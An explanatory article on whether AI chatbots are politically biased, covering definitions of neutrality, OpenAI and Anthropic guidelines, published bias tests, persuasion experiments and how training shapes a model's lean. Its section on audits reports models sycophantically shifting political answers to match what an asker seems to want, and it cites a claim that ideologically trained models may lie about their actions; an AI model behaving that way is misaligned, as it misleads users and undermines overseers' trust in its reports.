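# Are AI chatbots politically biased, and should governments mandate their neutrality?

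## What counts as political bias in a chatbot, and what its makers aim for

An AI chatbot is politically biased if its answers tend to favour one political side. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers who ask chatbots political questions have mostly found the answers to be left of centre, and US conservatives have accused AI companies of building progressive politics into a product that much of the public now consults. The companies say they aim for neutrality and are getting closer to it. In July 2025 the US government issued an executive order that sets neutrality conditions for the models federal agencies buy. Much of the dispute is about what "neutral" means, because a chatbot can meet one definition and fail another.

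A chatbot is a product that a company builds on a large language model (a "model" for short), a system that learns from text to predict and produce language. Political bias can enter at several points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up its opinions and phrasing along with its facts. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the company adjusts the model to give more of the kind they preferred. If raters slightly prefer one side's arguments, some of that preference will carry over to the model. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The company can rewrite this prompt in an afternoon, whereas pretraining a large model takes months.

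### Refusing, balancing or answering

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should ban semi-automatic rifles. The chatbot can decline to discuss gun policy, set out the cases for and against a ban with the evidence each side relies on, or answer yes or no and give its reasons.

Refusal is cautious. It lets a company with customers in every party avoid taking sides, and a chatbot that won't discuss rifles can't mislead anyone about them. But the user gets no answer, and if the chatbot argues for gun control but declines to argue for gun rights, the refusals are themselves a form of bias. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, went further and called refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that it endorses the status quo. That seems too strong for a chatbot that refuses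 all sides equally, though even then refusal probably suits people who are content with existing law.

Setting out the sides leaves the decision with the user, which matters when millions of people use the same model and a small influence on their views could add up. But somebody still has to choose which sides to include, which evidence to cite and which argument to put last. Balance also misleads where the facts are settled. Most gun deaths in the United States are suicides, and a chatbot that presented this as disputed would leave its user worse informed than one that stated it plainly. Political questions tend to mix matters of evidence with value judgments. In a debate over a rifle ban, whether the ban would save lives is a matter of evidence, some of it unsettled, while how many lives would justify it is a value judgment.

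A direct answer is at least useful, and an open opinion is easier to argue with than a slanted summary. On some moral questions, nobody wants a chatbot to stay neutral. But scale is a problem, because a newspaper columnist's readers can turn to other columnists, while a chatbot's opinion on rifles would reach all its users and come from a training process that none of them chose.

In practice, companies mix these responses according to the question. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model asked whether the Earth is flat should go by the evidence. Asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Asked whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" on questions with no valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.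 The scheme is sensible, but somebody has to sort the questions, and people disagree about how to sort the hardest ones. Many opponents of abortion regard it as a violation of a fundamental human right, and many supporters say the same of a ban.

### What "neutral" can mean

In the simplest sense, a chatbot is neutral if it expresses no opinion, but it can still bias an answer about rifles by mentioning only the studies that support one side.

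Neutrality can also mean even-handedness, which is giving requests from opposing political sides equal depth, engagement and quality. If one user wants an essay for the rifle ban and another wants an essay against it, the two essays should be equally good. Neutrality could also mean accuracy, which can conflict with even-handedness. Where the evidence favours one side, two equally persuasive essays will make the weaker case look stronger than it is. An accurate answer may please one party far more than the other because that party is right on the point.

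Accuracy isn't enough either, Jonathan Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, because people can be deceived in many ways using only true facts. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, also argues that a neutral chatbot can change people's minds. If a company trained a model by penalising any shift in users' voting intentions, the model would learn to keep people where they are, if necessary by hiding information or lying, because the training would penalise changes of mind made for good reasons as well as bad ones. So a shift towards a candidate after users talk to a chatbot doesn't by itself prove bias. It depends on whether good arguments or omissions caused the shift.

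Stray's own proposal is "maximum equal approval". By this standard, the best answer on a controversial topic is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. He sees this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

Suppose a company shows two draft answers on the rifle ban to equally large groups of gun-control and gun-rights supporters. 70% of the gun-control group and 40% of the gun-rights group approve of Draft A, while 60% of each group approve of Draft B. Draft B is the more neutral answer under Stray's rule. It would still be more neutral if Draft A's figures were 90% and 50%, even though Draft A would then please more people in total (70% on average, against 60%), because the rule trades some overall approval for fairness between the groups.

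This goal can be read in two ways. Suppose a Draft C wins approval from 90% of one group and 70% of the other. Both groups prefer it to Draft B, but a strict demand for equal percentages would reject it. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. With two groups, that means choosing the answer whose lower approval rate is highest, so Draft C wins, 70% to 60%. This second reading seems better, since it's hard to see who gains from rejecting an answer that both groups prefer.

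Either way, people are judging whether the answer represents them, so a majority on each side could approve of an answer that contains a factual error. Someone also has to decide what the sides are and whom to survey, which is awkward when a dispute has five sides or hardly anyone holds a view. Stray concedes that the process won't always give an ideal result, but defends it as a democratic default when nobody has more specific knowledge to go on.

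His proposal belongs to a wider line of work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, described three forms. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or match the spread of opinion in some population, so that it would favour the rifle ban about as often as the public does. Most users would find the last form odd in a chatbot, but it might suit a researcher simulating a survey. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argued that full neutrality is impossible because the data, the algorithms and the users all introduce biases, and that developers should aim for approximations. Some of these apply to a single answer, others to a whole system or to the range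 of systems on offer.

### OpenAI's position since 2023

Users shared examples of ChatGPT praising Joe Biden in verse but declining to do the same for Donald Trump. OpenAI responded in February 2023 that its guidelines prohibited raters from favouring any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were bugs.

OpenAI's first Model Spec followed in May 2024. Its default behaviours, as listed in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. OpenAI later loosened the second rule. In one worked example from the October 2025 edition, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind. The approved reply argues for taxes, and the reply that politely declines to persuade counts as a violation. The model was still forbidden to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

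OpenAI made a major revision to its Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* linked the new emphasis on neutrality and multiple perspectives to heated complaints about ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI settled on the principle that ChatGPT should be objective by default, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete, and repeated it in *Intellectual freedom by design*.

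In the October 2025 edition's examples, if a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, the model should give the main arguments for and against without a verdict. If asked whether it believes in affirmative action, it may say that it has no opinion and offer to present several. If a user insists that it pick a side, it may flip an imaginary coin. OpenAI wanted the model to present the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it, rather than give every view equal time. Those two criteria can conflict, and the text gives no rule for when they do.

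These are defaults that outside developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch off. A developer may instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the person chatting with it may not know. But for ChatGPT, its own product, OpenAI pointed in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also explained that the model may adapt its tone and style to hints from the user but should depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that any change of viewpoint is made openly.

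OpenAI has checked some of these choices against public opinion. It asked people to rank answers, compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the principle of objectivity, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. It seems people may like the principle but still disagree about a particular answer.

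OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. The guidance on contested topics changed little. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what they would probably like to hear.

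That last clause guards against sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear. The clause is needed because the same revision encourages the model to draw on past chats and memories when it interprets a request. A chatbot that remembers a user's complaints about gun owners could easily start agreeing with those complaints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red-line principles unchanged, including the promise about system messages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

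### Anthropic's norms for Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, takes even-handedness as its main standard. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company asks Claude to offer no unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. This comes close to Stray's idea of approval but doesn't involve a survey.

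Anthropic pursues these norms partly through the system prompt and partly through training that rewards answers that match written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration without taking sides. Under the traits, Claude also undertakes not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This is in some tension with the norm that it should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, because a good enough case does alter views. Whether the two conflict depends largely on what counts as "unduly". As with OpenAI, the norms apply to the company's own platforms, and outside developers may configure Claude differently.

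The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 takes the same approach. In it, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides and keeps a professional reticence about hot-button issues. Anthropic adds that this reticence does not justify false balance where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz says the companies use different methods, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. The two methods should produce much the same answer to a question about rifles.

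### How each company graded its own models

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, with five questions on each that run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for instance, one user demands to know why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another declares that it is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border. A model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five axes:

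- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, and charged ones a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts led to more bias than charged conservative ones. The overall score doesn't show which way a model leans, because none of the five axes runs from left to right. But when the models were biased, they often amplified the user's stance and rarely dismissed it, so they probably went along with angry liberals more readily than with angry conservatives.

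OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred touched on politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, which is still low but a hundred times the reported share.

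Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compares a chatbot's answers to requests from opposing sides of a contentious subject. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of these prompts on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two answers in each pair matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would earn a low mark.

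| Model | Even-handedness | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The right-hand column gives a reason to be careful when comparing the others. Claude ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to ask for the behaviour being tested, while GPT-5 ran with none. Anthropic says system prompts can make an appreciable difference, though Gemini came top without one, so a high score doesn't require one. The test also covered mainly US politics and only single replies to short prompts, whereas real users may argue with a chatbot for an hour.

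A model could score high on even-handedness by being equally one-sided for users on either side. Anthropic separately counted how often responses acknowledged opposing views, which was 46% of the time for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. Much of the even-handedness therefore came from answers that were one-sided to the same degree, which is reasonable when users ask for persuasive essays. Refusals were uncommon, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

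Both companies graded their own models by standards they wrote themselves. OpenAI based its reference answers on its own Spec and had a GPT-5 model grade GPT-5. Anthropic had a Claude model grade itself and another Claude model, then had GPT-5 regrade a subsample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, against 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows that the grading is consistent but not that it is right, since models that learned from similar text may well share a blind spot. Anthropic's results did put two competitors nominally ahead of Claude, which counts a little against the suspicion that the test was rigged, and the company released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test.

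How biased a chatbot appears depends on the standard used. OpenAI found GPT-5 near-objective on ordinary questions, while Anthropic ranked it fifth out of six models. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI looked for faults within a single answer and Anthropic looked for differences between two answers.

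## What tests of chatbots and experiments on users show

Independent researchers first tested chatbots with the quizzes people take to find out their own politics. In early 2023 Jochen Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic left–right scale and a social libertarian–authoritarian scale. ChatGPT's answers were left-libertarian. Fabio Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as itself, as a Democrat and as a Republican, and its answers as itself were much closer to the ones it gave as a Democrat. David Rozado reported in 2024 that most of the 24 models he tested leaned left. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's.

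Most of these tests make the model pick from a fixed list of options. Paul Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that models often answer differently if they can write freely, or if the researcher merely rewords the instructions, and they compared the political compass test to a spinning arrow. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) goes further, arguing that the left lean may be a product of the format because a forced choice rules out a balanced answer. The model in that study gave balanced replies to all 84 prompts. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because forcing models to take a side doesn't explain why they so often take the same one.

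*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how test setup affects scores by running eight openly available models through 300 versions of the Political Compass Test. The versions varied in the wording of the instructions, the answer format, the order of the options and the language (14 in all). Wording, format and language all changed the scores considerably. Most models were still left-libertarian on average, so the direction of their lean was more stable than their exact position.

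They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 questions count towards the economic score, while 43 count towards the social score and one counts towards neither. Because there are so few economic questions, switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves the score by 1.11 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 0.47 for a social question. In their design, a model that guesses at random scores exactly at the centre on average, so a very small model with a centrist score may only be guessing.

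### When a conservative asks

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether chatbots' answers depend on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses by giving six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) a 25-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, and the Political Compass Test.

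For the survey questions, the researchers knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered, so they could work out which party each model was closer to. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match the other. On a four-option scale from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", for example, "somewhat favour" is close to "strongly favour", and "strongly oppose" is far from it.

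All six models leaned left on all three tests when given no information about the asker. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57–63% of the survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 most partisan ones. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each of the 500 questions that most divide the parties. In it, the asker identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat and asked for the model's view. For 30 of the questions, they also had the models guess which answer the asker wanted to hear.

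| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | How often the model guesses that the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence reversed the lean of all six models, while the progressive one barely changed their answers. Part of the difference arises because a model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points. Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who expects left-of-centre answers. When they asked the models to describe this person, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They conclude that the tests partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined auditor.

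That seems right, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer as a conservative would, and the researchers accept that some of the shift probably comes from models following an instruction. They reply that the models which leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, whereas a model with firm opinions should have shifted less. But there are only six models, and if they all give roughly the same answers to a conservative, the ones that started further left must have moved further, whatever the cause. A model's account of what an asker wants may also not reflect what produced its answer.

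Törnberg and Schimmel still call the default lean real. All six models answer more like Democrats than Republicans on most partisan questions. The Political Compass Test, if anything, understates the lean, because by their count 36 of its statements are right-wing and 20 left-wing, so agreeing with everything moves a respondent's score to the right. The lean also isn't limited to answers given to academics. A student doing civics homework got almost the same answers as an unidentified asker. A retiree and an "ordinary American" got answers about 0.03 further right on their scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. A conservative will probably get the default answers unless he mentions his politics, in which case he may well get conservative ones.

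### From questionnaires to votes

A model may also agree with a party's principles without supporting its bills. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He then asked leading models to vote on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight of them usually answered, and he compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

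The eight models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on the Smartvote questionnaire, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it leaned on the referendums. Barmettler suggests that left-wing parties more often want change, and that models answer more cautiously when a proposal has costs. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

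This account fits those two models better than the other six, which voted yes about half the time. Smartvote is also not especially abstract. It asks about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, for example, and supplies arguments on both sides, whereas the main referendum test used only a short summary. The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 agreed with the voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, and since centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Switzerland, a model that answered from memory would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters for referendums held after a model's release, but some models had only eight such votes.

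Tests using votes from other parliaments have found the more familiar lean to the left. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. In all three countries the models landed around the centre-left and well away from the conservative right. Most of the models were small or old (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, for example), and they saw only what each motion proposed, without the reasons for it. Still, asking models about concrete proposals evidently isn't enough by itself to remove the lean.

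### Open-ended answers

Few people give a chatbot a multiple-choice quiz, so its open-ended answers are better evidence. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three measures of free text with the usual quizzes. He compared the chatbots' vocabulary with that of members of Congress, since Democrats talk more about "gun violence" and Republicans more about "illegal immigrants". He also had another model classify the chatbots' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and score how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. The chatbots he tested, which are now old, leaned left on every measure, though to varying degrees.

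Potter, Lai and colleagues got similar results before the 2024 US election. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), models wrote at greater length about the good points of Joe Biden's policies and the bad points of Donald Trump's. Röttger, the critic of forced-choice tests, later tested open-ended writing on debated issues and found that models aligned closely with Democrats, according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026).

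The best-known recent test is the Washington Post's, from June 2026. The newspaper put 30 political questions to six chatbots and sorted each answer by whether it gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reported these results:

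| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya's score is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on conservative principles. GPT-5.5's figure is also striking, but the Post capped answers at 30 words, which is hardly enough for one argument, let alone two. With more room, GPT-5.5 presents both sides much more often, though it still tilts left. The cap doesn't explain why the one argument that fit was so often left-wing, or how Gemini managed to give both.

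The results also depend on which questions are asked. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Post's method counts that as balance, and would score a chatbot that opposed wars of conquest as left-leaning, though most American conservatives would presumably not want the argument made on their behalf. The death penalty is a better test because most Americans have supported it for decades. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it.

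### What readers perceive

The Post modelled its test on a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in which ordinary Americans judged chatbots' answers. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people pairs of answers without naming the models. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 judgments, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

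*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it stronger. This agreement is the most useful part of the study, because a slant seen only by Republicans might have reflected their own politics more than the chatbots' answers. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, whose average perceived slant was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

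Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also gave the models a one-sentence instruction to take a neutral stance. The new answers acknowledged more uncertainty and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. People saw less slant in them, rated them as better and trusted them more. The change in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. Hall warns, however, that perceived neutrality doesn't guarantee accuracy.

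In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since tested Stray's standard of "maximum equal approval" on 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and asked people on each side of an issue whether they approved of the chatbots' answers. When given almost no instructions, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all won more approval from the liberal side. Grok didn't, though it leaned one way or the other on particular issues.

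They also had GPT-5.4 write balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percentage points. People liked them almost as much as answers that took their own side, with a loss of under 10%. A company can therefore offer balanced answers without losing much approval from partisans, at least on questions of values, the only kind studied.

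Grok is the hardest chatbot to place politically. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, people rated the models of xAI, Grok's maker, the second most left-leaning. In a later round, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, they rated Grok the most left-leaning. But *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports a different result from Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots in 2026. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. These studies used different methods and different versions of Grok. Brookings, a Washington think tank, quizzed seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

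### Voting advice in Europe

Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) gave several models a candidate test that the Danish news outlet Altinget published for the 2022 general election. The models' answers were centrist or left of centre. When the researchers asked directly for voting advice, all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties, and Brandl considers them unsuitable for giving such advice.

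The Dutch data protection authority found a different kind of distortion in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, when it gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases the top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Some parties, including the centrist CDA, almost never came first, even for voters who shared their positions exactly. A left–right average could miss this disadvantage to parties like the CDA, because errors towards the two ends partly cancel out.

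### Whether slanted answers change minds

A chatbot's political lean matters more if it changes what users think. Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the 2024 candidates with chatbots that were not instructed to persuade them. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Shu and colleagues (2026) found that even the summaries of historical events that a model writes by default nudged readers' opinions in a liberal direction.

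Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and had them discuss little-known political topics and divide up a city budget. People moved towards their chatbot's position, even when it belonged to the other side. The slanted chatbots were instructed to act as radical partisans, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about the effects of a mild slant.

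The largest experiments tested chatbots instructed to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points.

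*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, largely because the model made more factual claims in the conversation. The same methods also made those claims less accurate.

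## How training and company decisions shape a chatbot's politics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI companies slant their chatbots' answers on purpose. "It is 100% intentional," he said of AI censorship in December 2024, according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy group. He said AI companies "were born woke" and had hired people who used to censor social media, sometimes as many of them as engineers. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared the safety limits on chatbots to content moderation and saw both as ways for governments and activists to impose their views. He also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", and in an interview covered by Hot Air (2024), he described a future in which people deal with AI whenever they deal with health care, education or the government.

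David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, argues that teaching a model to lie for ideological reasons is unsafe because the company can no longer trust the model's reports of its own actions, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*.

A chatbot could become politically biased without anyone intending it. People at each company choose the training text, hire the raters and decide which answers count as harmful, and if most of them share a political outlook, they may not notice it in the product. Andreessen goes further and says the companies bias their chatbots on purpose.

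Researchers can test part of this claim by looking at base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. If a base model already leans left, the pretraining text is at least part of the cause. If the lean appears only after post-training (all the later training, including RLHF), the company's training caused it, though the company may not have intended it.

### The text models learn from

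In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues gave small language models extra pretraining on left-wing or right-wing news and social media posts. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally shifted towards the politics of the text.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured how political training text is. The study analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Two other models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

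| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.6 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 4.5 |

Most of the training text wasn't political, and only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. The labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance toward the left may be larger.

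Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the text with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. But eight issues is a small sample, and the four pretraining datasets are so similar (0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well. The researchers accept they haven't shown that changing the text would change the model.

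### Before and after post-training

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with US opinion polls. According to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), they found that base models started further right and moved left after fine-tuning.

Newer comparisons mostly agree. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 88,110 responses from 11 models to statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, collected using 30 prompts. In all three families of open models tested, the base versions scored around zero and the tuned versions scored further left.

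*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from a large US election survey to place the base and tuned versions of three models on the same scale as real voters. On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican were about 7 points apart. Two of the base models were near the centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was already left of it. After tuning, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen 2.5 had moved left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0.

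Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. "Amplifies" is probably more accurate. Their base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but a centrist score from a base model is hard to interpret. Faulborn and colleagues found that one base model leaned left or right depending on how they worded the request. In Ceron and colleagues' study, the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but less strongly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions and in several cases reversed the bias. Pretraining seems to leave a model with a weak, inconsistent lean, which post-training usually makes stronger and more consistent.

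### Example answers and raters

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences, such as RLHF, comes next. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout both stages with 550 questions on 11 topics.

The example answers shaped the models' stances early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The makers of Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration, but training the Llama model on Alpaca instead raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

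Bhatia and colleagues say that training on preferences then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take much the same stance. But in their figures, one common method raised support by 11 points on immigration and 20 on climate change, similar to the effect of Alpaca. The preferences used in that training came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so this is weak evidence about human raters.

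Fulay and colleagues came closer to testing the raters. In RLHF, a company usually trains a reward model on people's ratings to predict which answers they will prefer, then uses it to score the chatbot's answers during training. Fulay and colleagues used three publicly available reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have written better ones for the left.

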